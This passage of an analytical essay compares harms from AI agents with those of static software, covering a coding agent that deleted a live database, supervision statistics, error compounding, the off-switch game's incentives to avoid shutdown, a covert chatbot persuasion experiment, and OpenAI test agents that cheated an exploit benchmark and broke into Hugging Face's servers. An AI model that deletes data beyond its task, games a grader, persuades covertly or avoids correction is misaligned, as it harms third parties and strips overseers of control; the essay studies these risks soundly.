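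If PocketOS had used a fixed script for the same maintenance, with the same unrestricted token, the script would have stopped with an error when the credentials didn't match, unless someone had written a deletion into it. Requiring a person to confirm the deletion would probably also have prevented the loss. By the working test, the harm therefore came from both underspecification and directness of impact. The agent took a step that neither its operator nor the operator's static software would have taken. This happened during ordinary work and harmed real businesses, whereas the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident happened in a test with safeguards off.

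The incident supports the novelty view less strongly in other respects. The rental firms' customers were bystanders to a botched repair and, unlike the claimant's sister, were not useful to the agent's plan. A careless engineer with the same token could have made the same mistake, and Railway's system would have treated the request the same way. The remedies were also familiar: keeping test data away from live data, giving each token only the powers it needs, and making deletions reversible. Crane, a customer of both companies, calls the loss a failure by Cursor and Railway, while Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, emphasizes how loosely an agent's actions can follow from its instructions. Both have an interest in what they emphasize, but their explanations are compatible.

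### How often agents act alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives the most direct estimate of how closely people usually supervise agents, which two incidents can't show. It examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as reading a file or sending a message) that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public programming interface. About 80 per cent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule requiring approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent. Only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer.

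To produce these figures, Anthropic had its model, Claude, classify each call using the instructions and conversation around it. Privacy rules prevented staff from inspecting customers' data, so they checked the method on internal data where they could. When Claude found no human involvement, it was nearly always right, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. One cause was text from a person who wasn't directing the agent, such as a user's message that the agent was moderating. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. But some customers may review an agent's work later, where Claude couldn't see it, which would make the estimates too low.

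A person can be involved "in some way" without approving the action. 0.8 per cent of the sample is still about 8,000 calls. Whether an action is irreversible can depend on facts that don't appear in the call, as Railway's different treatment of deletions on its website and in its software interface shows. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell real work from tests or link separate calls into complete tasks, and tasks with many calls count more heavily in the sample.

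People seem to supervise agents less on complex tasks, where supervision might matter most. A person appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on highly complex ones, which included writing a compiler and finding unknown security flaws. Anthropic also studied its coding agent, Claude Code, where it could follow whole sessions. New users let the agent proceed without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, which rose to more than 40 per cent among users who had completed 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed. This could work well when a loss builds up over 45 minutes, but nine seconds is too short for a person to intervene.

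*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) measured what agents are able to do, which is separate from how closely people watch them. The study collected 177,436 publicly available agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, and sorted them by whether they read information, analyse it or change something outside the agent. Over those 16 months, the last group, action tools, rose from 27 to 65 per cent of use. General-purpose tools, such as those for operating a web browser or a whole computer, drove the increase. Most action tools supported medium-stakes work such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions were growing fast.

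Stein estimated tool use from download counts, which were available for tools on 3,854 servers (the small programs that connect agents to tools). A download doesn't prove that an agent ever used the tool. The study also doesn't show whether a person approved each action, because Stein treats autonomy as depending on how someone configures the agent. Still, the trend suggests that more agents are getting the kind of broad access that made the PocketOS deletion possible.

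These figures describe agents at the start of 2026 or earlier, and use has grown since. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and reported that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. The share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Even if the proportion of supervised actions has stayed the same, the number of unsupervised ones must have risen sharply.

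### Whether more autonomy means more harm

Among publicly reported AI incidents, harm was more common when the system took important steps without a person's approval. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 public reports from 2022 to September 2026 and records whether a real party suffered a consequence. In 336 of them, generative AI systems, such as those built on language models, took the action themselves. The registry sorts these by how independently the system acted. Harm occurred in 8 per cent of the records for assistants, which respond within an exchange a user has started, and in 8 per cent for copilots that needed approval for an important step. The share was 24 per cent for semi-autonomous agents, such as Replit's, which took several important steps without approval on a task a user had delegated. It was 54 per cent for fully autonomous agents,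 which kept running with no person approving what they did.

Much of this increase reflects how the events became public. Security researchers often find a weakness in an AI assistant and report it before anyone exploits it, which adds a record of an event that harmed no one. Attacks and accidents mostly become public because they hurt someone. Regrouping Kumar and colleagues' counts by how each event became public removes most of the pattern.

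| Level of autonomy | Records with realized harm | Attacks and accidents only | Reported weaknesses and research demonstrations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Approval needed | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

Kumar and colleagues made a similar adjustment for all 487 records. For each level of autonomy, they calculated the share of harmful records for each way that events became public, then averaged those shares using the same mix of ways for every level. The adjusted shares were 42 per cent for assistants, 41 per cent for systems that needed approval, 34 per cent for semi-autonomous agents and 45 per cent for fully autonomous ones. These figures cover more records than the first set, so they aren't a straightforward correction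 of it. The additional records include 44 that involve physical machines without generative AI, nearly all of which involved harm.

The adjusted figures do not rule out that autonomy makes a difference. The figure for systems that needed approval depends heavily on three records of attacks and accidents. More fundamentally, both series measure the share of reports that involve harm, and nobody knows how often people used each kind of system. Suppose two products each cause 30 harms in a million uses. If the first attracts only three other reports, while researchers report 300 weaknesses in the second, harm would appear in 91 per cent of the first product's reports and 9 per cent of the second's, even though both cause harm at the same rate.

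The registry also has no matched systems, such as two groups of agents with the same tasks and credentials where only one group needs approval. When an approval step prevents harm, there is rarely a report. If someone at PocketOS had refused the deletion, there probably would have been no incident.

The registry also can't show whether agents are more harmful than static systems, because it leaves out conventional software that ranks people or decides who is eligible for something, such as Robodebt and MiDAS. It counts each event once, however many people it hurts. Kumar and colleagues declare a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents, and they acknowledge that this bears on how they collected and labelled the records. But they state clearly that the registry can't be used to estimate risk.

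Agents can cause harm without an attacker. The registry contains 82 accidents in which an AI system acted without hostile prompting, and 77 of them harmed a real party.

### How much human review is worth

Removing a person from a process matters only as much as that person contributed to it. Suppose the benefits office's software makes 1,000 wrong deductions a month. If a clerk catches 100 of them, removing the clerk raises the number of claimants who lose money from 900 to 1,000, an increase of 11 per cent. If the clerk catches 600, the number rises from 400 to 1,000, an increase of 150 per cent.

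Human reviewers of static systems often seem to miss the systems' mistakes. In Michigan, investigators failed to catch many of the wrong fraud findings they reviewed from MiDAS. Knight's staff had 97 emails and a monitoring screen but did not catch the fault in time. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people often struggle to spot mistakes even in the output of conventional AI, and rely on it too much. It also cautions that most studies of oversight are theoretical or use artificial tasks, so there is little evidence about real workplaces.

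If human review is often nominal, a static system that acts directly may be only slightly worse than one whose decisions a clerk routinely approves. Likewise, an agent that needs approval for every step may be little safer than one that doesn't, if its user clicks "approve" without reading. The range of things the agent can do would then matter more than whether a person must formally approve them.

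Dhanorkar and colleagues found some support for this when they interviewed 17 developers who regularly use coding agents. The developers settled for oversight that was "efficient, not perfect". Some had trouble reviewing code that an agent had written, and treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. Besides checking finished work, the developers set limits before the agent started, planned the task with it, and watched it as it ran. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, so their habits may not be typical. Less experienced users probably find overseeing agents harder.

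Anthropic argues that rules requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It has a commercial interest in this view because it sells agents, but the interviews also suggest this. Approval is more promising when requests are rare and easy to judge. A clerk checking a disputed debt may have to redo the calculation, but someone who asked for a repair to a test system needs no expertise to refuse the deletion of a live database.

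But the person has to see what they are approving. The PocketOS agent's request identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers. Crane wants companies to make a person type the volume's name, or confirm by text message or email, so that an agent can't complete the step itself. Railway's 48-hour delay works even if nobody is paying attention when the request goes through. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, so the delay would have saved the database. It would not help with a threatening letter that a claimant's sister had already read.

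## How mistakes and overreach build up over many steps

The PocketOS agent did its damage with one request, but most agents work through dozens or hundreds of steps, and later steps use the results of earlier ones. A mistake can therefore spread from one step to the next, which it can't do in a list of separate decisions.

A static system that decides N separate cases with an error rate of q makes about qN wrong decisions. If the benefits office's flagging software decides 100,000 claims and gets 1 per cent of them wrong, about 1,000 claimants suffer and the other 99,000 are unaffected. The errors may share a cause, as Robodebt's false debts did, and then many can occur at once.

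If each step an agent takes has a probability p of being right, the agent completes n steps without an error with probability pⁿ. At 99 per cent per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per step, it is about 90 per cent.

When each of an agent's steps depends on the one before, a single mistake can make many later steps wrong. Suppose the agent misreads a claimant's monthly pay as weekly pay, then uses the wrong figure to calculate an overpayment, write a letter, negotiate a repayment plan and set up a deduction. At a 1 per cent error rate, a hundred dependent steps contain one original mistake on average, the same as a hundred separate decisions. But if every step after a mistake inherits it, more than a third of the dependent steps will be wrong on average, compared with one in a hundred of the separate decisions.

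Static systems also work in steps. Robodebt went from an averaged income to a debt collector, but the steps were few and the same for everyone, so the department could have checked each one once. An agent may take a different series of steps for each claimant.

### The half-life model

Most of the evidence on how agents perform on longer tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has agents attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve to each agent's success rate to estimate the task length at which the agent would succeed half the time. This length, called the agent's 50 per cent time horizon, is the time a skilled person needs for the task, not the time the agent spends on it.

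*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a horizon of 59 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate, but only 15 minutes at 80 per cent.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for this gap. He supposed that an agent runs the same risk of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human time. Its success rate then falls as a radioactive substance decays, and the 50 per cent horizon is its half-life:

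S(t) = (1/2)^(t/T₅₀)

Here S(t) is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes, and T₅₀ is the 50 per cent horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50 per cent chance of doing Monday's work has a 25 per cent chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model also predicts that the horizon is about a third of T₅₀ for an 80 per cent success rate, a seventh for 90 per cent and a seventieth for 99 per cent. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 19 minutes, close to the 15 minutes that Kwa and colleagues measured. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many smaller ones, that failing any one of them means failing the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

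### Repairing errors and repeating them

The half-life model fails if an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. That risk would fall if the agent noticed and repaired its errors. Suppose the payment system rejects a deduction because it is larger than the claimant's benefit, and the agent goes back and finds the misread pay figure. An agent that is right 99 per cent of the time at each step has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 steps. If it repairs nine in ten of its mistakes like this, its chance rises to 90 per cent, the same as for an agent that is right 99.9 per cent of the time at each step.

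The risk would rise if one error made others more likely. For example, if an agent's notes contain the wrong pay figure for a claimant, the agent may treat the claimant's genuine payslip as a forgery because the figures don't match.

Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs and saw that newer models were much better at adapting after a mistake than older ones, which often repeated the action that had failed. But agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback. A debt-recovery agent would often lack clear feedback about its mistakes, because when a claimant pays a false debt, the payment looks like a success.

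By February 2026 Ord had changed his mind about the constant risk. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord describes an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve:

S(t) = (1/2)^((t/T₅₀)^k)

When k equals 1, this is the half-life model. When k is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for most AI models and 0.37 for people. On a task twice as long as its 50 per cent horizon, an agent with a k of 0.6 would succeed 35 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent under the half-life model. A person would succeed 41 per cent of the time on a task twice as long as their own horizon.

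This curve can appear even when neither agents nor people recover from mistakes, so it doesn't show that agents recover or that people recover better. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10 per cent risk of failure per hour and the other half carry a 50 per cent risk. In the first hour, 30 per cent of the tasks fail. Those still going are mostly the easier ones, so only 24 per cent of them fail in the second hour, even though the risk in each task hasn't changed.

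METR's own results suggest that tasks do differ this much. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Independent, equally likely slips would not produce this split.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of success against task length, however precisely measured, can't rule out that an agent's risk of failure rises within a task. Repeated runs of the same task help to separate differences between tasks from changes within them. Zhao describes another analysis that used repeated runs and found that the risk rises, but that finding depends on the assumption that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as they would be on their own.

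Zhao tested this assumption on two openly available models in four experiments. In each experiment, asking a model for twice as many steps made it less accurate on the opening steps, which were the same in the short and long versions of the task. Going by the point estimates, the biggest reason was the longer lists in the longer task's instructions. A longer task can therefore make an agent less accurate from the start, before it has made any mistake that could cause another. Experiments need to score each step separately to show whether one error makes the next more likely.

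### How long a task agents can finish

The 50 per cent horizon doubled about every seven months in Kwa and colleagues' data, and has since grown faster. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gave METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours. The 95 per cent confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

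The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than their lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's figures under different assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

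Agents also do worse where success is hard to check. In one of METR's new tasks, models designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents at OpenAI completed 46 per cent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours.

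A benefits office would want an agent that succeeds far more than half the time. Under the half-life model, an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours could do tasks of about 35 minutes with 99 per cent reliability. If k is 0.6, the task length drops to about two minutes. Ord adds that the curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99 per cent horizon 20 times as long. METR doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring it accurately would take many more tasks, all very short.

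Agents with longer horizons won't necessarily do less harm through their mistakes, because people give better agents longer tasks. If the office doubles the length of its tasks whenever the agent's horizon doubles, the agent will fail at the same share of its tasks, and each failure will leave twice as much work to check and undo.

METR's success rate also doesn't distinguish harmless failures from harmful ones. An agent that gives up without doing damage and an agent that deletes the database both count as failures.

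### The chance of an out-of-scope action

When the approved methods keep failing, an agent may try one that its operator didn't approve, and each further attempt gives it another chance to do so. In Bouke's model, a run has up to K attempts and can end at any of them in four ways. The agent may complete the task within its limits (with probability s), stop safely by reporting a problem or asking a person for help (g), or take an out-of-scope action that has an effect (e). A monitor may also halt the run (d). The chance that the run ends at a given attempt is therefore h = s + g + e + d.

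For an out-of-scope action to happen at attempt t, the run must first get through t − 1 attempts without ending, which has probability (1 − h)^(t − 1). The agent must then take the action, which has probability e. Adding this up over all K attempts gives the chance of an out-of-scope action during the run:

F(K) = (e/h)[1 − (1 − h)^K]

The part in square brackets is the chance that the run has ended within K attempts, and e/h is the share of endings that are out-of-scope actions.

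Bouke works through two cases with a limit of ten attempts, in which only completion or an out-of-scope action can end the run sooner. If each has a 1 per cent chance per attempt, the chance that an attempt ends the run, h, is 0.02, and the chance of an out-of-scope action within ten attempts, F(10), is 0.5 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰), or about 9 per cent. If each has a 10 per cent chance, h is 0.2 and F(10) is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or about 45 per cent. The agent is as likely to succeed as to overstep in both cases, but the risk of overstepping within ten attempts is about five times as high in the second, where runs end sooner.

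The gap closes as the agents make more attempts. With 100 attempts, the risk in the slower case rises from 9 to 43 per cent, and with unlimited attempts it reaches 50 per cent in both cases. A ten-attempt test could therefore make an agent look much safer than it would be in a job that allows a hundred. An office willing to accept a 5 per cent risk could give the slower agent five attempts but not six.

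An agent's readiness to stop matters most when it can't complete the task within its limits, as in six of the 22 incidents that Bouke audited. Suppose the benefits office's agent must recover a debt from someone who has left the country, and no approved method can work. Then s is zero, and an agent that never gives up will overstep if it has enough attempts.

| Agent with an impossible task | Risk within 10 attempts | Risk within 100 attempts |
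|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of overstepping per attempt, never stops | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% chance of overstepping per attempt, never stops | 5% | 39% |
| 1% chance of overstepping and 9% chance of stopping safely per attempt | 7% | 10% |

Halving the chance that an agent oversteps on each attempt, for instance by restricting its access, helps more over ten attempts than making it readier to stop. Over a hundred attempts, readiness to stop helps far more, because few runs then last long enough for the small risks to add up.

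These calculations assume that the chances stay the same throughout a run. In practice, an agent might become more reckless after repeated failures, or more cautious when it knows it has few attempts left. Bouke found no published evaluation that reported enough data to estimate all the chances in the model. The formula is useful for comparing safeguards, but nobody can yet use it to predict how often a particular agent will overstep.

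A static system can also retry indefinitely. A mailing program may send the same undeliverable letter every week for years, but it won't look up the claimant's sister instead. By the working test, then, the growing risk of overreach comes from the agent's freedom to change its method, although an old remedy, a simple cap on attempts, can limit that risk.

### Running many agents at once

Suppose the office gives N agents separate cases, each with the same limit of K attempts. The chance that at least one takes an out-of-scope action is

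1 − (1 − F(K))^N

If each agent has a 9 per cent risk of taking such an action, ten agents have a 62 per cent chance of at least one. A single agent with 100 attempts has a lower risk, 43 per cent, because its run ends when it completes the task, whereas when one of the ten finishes, the other nine continue.

The formula assumes that the agents' runs are independent, but ten copies of one model, using the same tools in the same office, may well react to an obstacle in the same way. Bouke points out that keeping them from communicating doesn't make them independent. If they always behaved identically, either all ten would overstep or none would, and the risk of an incident would stay at 9 per cent. If no two ever overstepped together, it would be 91 per cent. Shared behaviour can make an incident less likely, but more agents overstep when an incident does occur.

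Agents that exchange findings are harder to model. One could treat them as a single agent with N times as many attempts, but Bouke calls this only a hypothesis to test, because sharing information may change how likely each agent is to succeed, stop or overstep.

### Whether small influences add up

Chan and colleagues also expected harm from actions that each look trivial, as when a recommender system gradually changes what its users want. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether small acts of persuasion build up. They built a chatbot with web search and other common features and ran the experiment with 3,160 registered voters from three US states.

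After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The chatbot was told to raise the subject only when it fit naturally into the conversation. Other participants used the same chatbot without this instruction, and at the end of eight weeks, some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

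The covert persuasion shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect. It had a small but statistically significant effect on a broader measure that combined three questions. The single open conversation shifted support by 21 points.

Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the influence over the eight weeks. One reason was that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot raised it in 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of participants never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But low exposure can't be the whole explanation, because the third of participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings heard the arguments more than twice as often as the third with the fewest, yet their opinions moved no further.

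Part of any effect may also wear off between conversations. In an earlier test on the same platform, the chatbot gave some participants a favourable view of social media, and about 40 per cent of the effect was gone three weeks later. The researchers measured the 21-point shift immediately after the open conversation, so part of it might have faded too.

These results count against the assumption that many small nudges must eventually produce a large change. They don't rule out the kind of system Chan and colleagues had in mind, one that developers would train over a long period to change its users. Velez and colleagues gave their chatbot one restrained instruction and didn't train it on which arguments had worked. A company could try a more forceful approach, although participants noticed even this restrained one and were less willing to keep using the chatbot. Velez and colleagues also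 note that an effect of this size could matter in a close election.

### Feedback loops in static systems

Defenders of the continuity view can reply that harms from static systems have long built up through feedback. In predictive policing, the best-known example, police forces use software to predict where crime will occur, send officers there, and add whatever the officers find to the records used for the next prediction.

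Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, but by chance the police have recorded 11 incidents in the first and 10 in the second. Software sends each day's patrol to the neighbourhood with more recorded incidents, and the officers record one incident a day wherever they go. After 100 days, the first neighbourhood has 111 recorded incidents and the second still has 10. The software had no goal, and each day it correctly identified the neighbourhood with more recorded crime.

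In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler, Neville and colleagues proved with a mathematical model that predictive policing software can keep sending police to the same places whatever the true crime rate. Including crimes reported by residents weakens this feedback loop but doesn't remove it. If residents of both neighbourhoods in the example also reported one incident a day, the records after 100 days would show 211 incidents in one and 110 in the other, a ratio of nearly two to one. Ensign and colleagues also found that changing which records go into the software can prevent the loop and allow the software to learn the true rates.

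The loop can make an existing injustice worse. *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) describes research by Kristian Lum and William Isaac showing that PredPol, a popular policing product, would identify predominantly Black neighbourhoods as crime hotspots. More patrols there lead to more arrests, which become new data. The chapter describes a similar loop in hiring, where software learns from past choices and its own choices become the next examples it learns from.

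Policing software changes what the police record. A prediction can also change the outcome itself, which researchers call performative prediction. Perdomo and colleagues set out the mathematics in 2020, as *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) recounts. Suppose a bank charges more interest to borrowers it considers risky, and the higher payments cause some of them to default. For one group of borrowers, the relationship might be

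actual default rate = 5% + 0.5 × predicted default rate

If the bank predicts that 5 per cent of borrowers will default, 7.5 per cent do. It updates the prediction to 7.5 per cent and raises its interest rate, and 8.75 per cent default. After more rounds, both figures settle at 10 per cent. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable, because the outcomes give the bank no reason to change its prediction. The prediction is now correct, but half of the defaults would not have happened without it. If each extra point of predicted risk caused at least one extra point of defaults, the figures would never settle, and the bank would keep raising its interest rate until nobody in the group could afford to borrow.

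An accuracy check could miss this harm because the bank's final prediction matches what happens. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) goes further and proves that a predictor can agree with the average outcomes it helped cause, across many groups of people, and still have the highest possible expected loss. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* argues that institutions should therefore keep examining how their predictions affect people, rather than treat a stable point as the solution.

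### Compounding within a run and through institutions

Static systems can therefore compound harm without pursuing a goal, so compounding in general isn't new with agents and doesn't support the novelty view. But harm compounds differently within an agent's run than it does through an institution.

An agent carries its mistakes forward itself, in its notes and in the results of its earlier actions. It may take a hundred steps in an hour, each building on earlier ones. The loops in policing and lending are slower. Policing predictions have to pass through patrols and arrest records before they shape new predictions, and a lending loop has to wait for borrowers to default. Learned pricing falls in between, because each program responds to a situation that includes the other's last price. People take part at many points in the slower loops, so they have more chances to break them, but they may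 see no reason to because the new data seem to confirm the old predictions.

The remedies also differ. Ensign and colleagues could prevent the policing loop by changing the data that go into the software, which protects every neighbourhood at once. An agent's mistake may affect only one run, and the office can find it by reading that run's log, if it kept one. Stopping the agent ends the chain, but switching off the policing software leaves the skewed arrest records in place, and officers may keep using them to plan patrols.

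The two kinds of compounding can also reinforce each other. Suppose the recovery agent wrongly marks several hundred disputed debts as settled, and the office later uses those records to train its flagging software. The software will learn to treat similar claimants as owing money and will flag more of them the following year, even if the office has stopped using the agent by then.

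## Continuing despite limits and correction

Switching off the recovery agent would end its chain of errors if the agent actually stops, and a cap on attempts or an order to leave relatives alone works only if the agent obeys it. The flagging software doesn't raise this problem because its score for a claim is the same whether or not the office plans to run the software tomorrow, so nothing in its calculation favours staying on. But an agent whose goal is to recover money this quarter will recover less if someone stops it in the first week. This difference is the basis for the argument that only a system that pursues a goal has a reason to avoid correction.

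### Why being stopped conflicts with a goal

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a later dispute about how easy that would be. Some writers held that a machine has no reason to resist being switched off unless someone programs it to preserve itself. Omohundro had argued in 2008 that self-preservation is an instrumental goal, because a machine must keep running to achieve almost anything else. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the paper, summarized this argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

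An agent that compares plans by their results can have a reason to avoid interruption without fearing it. It will rate a plan lower if someone is likely to interrupt it, and higher if the plan includes a step that makes interruption less likely. But stopping the agent doesn't set back its goal if another agent would finish the job just as well, or if the goal itself includes obeying the office.

### The off-switch game

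Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled the dispute as a game between a person and a machine. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to allow it. The machine aims to do what is best for the person but is uncertain what that is.

Suppose the recovery agent has prepared a batch of deductions from people who dispute their debts. Making the deductions is worth +10 to the office if it would want them and −10 if it would not. The agent estimates a 60 per cent chance that the office would want them. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the agent asks, and the office allows the deductions only when it wants them, the average value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Asking is worth 4 more than acting at once because the office can refuse deductions it does not want, which prevents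 an average loss of 4.

The advantage shrinks as the agent becomes more certain.

| Agent's estimate that the office wants the deductions | Value of acting at once | Value of letting the office decide | Advantage of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Now suppose the agent's goal is simply to collect money, and the batch is worth +10 towards that goal whatever the office thinks. Asking first is worth only 6, because there is a 40 per cent chance that the office will refuse. The agent loses 4 by asking, so it has a reason to avoid the check. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should make machines uncertain about their objectives, and have them treat a person's decision to switch them off as evidence about what the person wants.

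### When the person judges badly

The calculation assumes the person judges well. If the office is wrong 10 per cent of the time, asking is worth 5 instead of 6. If it is wrong 40 per cent of the time, asking is worth 2, the same as acting at once. With equal stakes on both sides, an agent that leans towards acting should ask only if the office's error rate is lower than the agent's own chance of being wrong. An agent that is 90 per cent sure would gain nothing by asking an office that is wrong 10 per cent of the time.

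An agent that is completely certain does worse if it asks anyone who might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think an agent is sometimes right not to ask. Their example is a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. But the same reasoning could lead a confident agent to treat its operator as too unreliable to switch it off.

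The decision to switch the agent off must also carry information. If the office approved or refused each batch by tossing a coin, asking would be worth 1, half the value of acting, so the agent would do better to act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a shutdown to a lightning strike, which gives the agent no information about its plan.

*The Off-Switch Game* models human error by assuming that the machine's beliefs follow a bell curve and that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that these assumptions are usually unrealistic. It calculates the machine's choice for any pattern of beliefs and errors, and finds that the choice depends on only five statistics. The machine can therefore have an incentive to defer to people even if its beliefs don't follow a bell curve, but no general rule guarantees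 that incentive.

The original game also assumes that the person knows enough about the plan to judge it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left cases where the person doesn't for future work, and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) examines limited information. In practice, a clerk who sees only a batch number can't tell a good batch from a bad one. The 2024 paper also refers to the "problem of fully updated deference". A machine that keeps learning from people's decisions may eventually become almost certain of what they want, and the table shows that it then has almost no reason to ask.

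Misplaced confidence causes the same problem sooner. If an agent is 99 per cent sure of an action that people would reject 40 per cent of the time, it estimates the advantage of asking at 0.1 when the true figure is 4. Claude Mythos 5's weak arguments that its targets were simulated had a similar effect because they made continuing seem harmless.

The game is also limited because it describes what an ideal reasoner would do. Today's agents are language models that developers largely reward for completing tasks, and they don't calculate the value of asking. The game identifies a reason to avoid correction, but only evidence from real agents can show how often they act as if they had that reason.

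### What happened at Hugging Face

The largest case so far began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never planned to release. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must exploit a weakness in a piece of software and bring back a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

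The agents went beyond the limits OpenAI had set and looked for answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets, reached some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that agents copied some private test data into a public dataset. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and an account at another service. On OpenAI's own network, they took control of a research cluster, which the company then had to rebuild. OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

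In its first statement about the case, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". Most of the agents already had the correct string, which they had also obtained by cheating. They had read a public description of the test and believed the grader would check whether they had found the string in the intended way, so they kept looking for something that would pass that check. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the intrusion didn't improve their scores.

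Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that earlier tests had already shown that models could carry out such an attack, and treats the models' choice to do so as a separate matter. The novelty view depends on that choice. A fixed program that submitted answers to ExploitGym would not have broken into another company, and neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face wanted the intrusion. Unlike the UK AI Security Institute incident in the same month, the intrusion also caused actual harm, since Hugging Face lost private data and had to investigate and repair its systems.

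Hugging Face detected the activity, contained it and disclosed it on 16 July, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that the chief executive, Clement Delangue, later asked OpenAI for "radical transparency", including details of the attack that others could study, and for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences. OpenAI stopped the tests, withdrew the research model and paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI also began to expand training that rewards agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

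### What the audit of 22 incidents found

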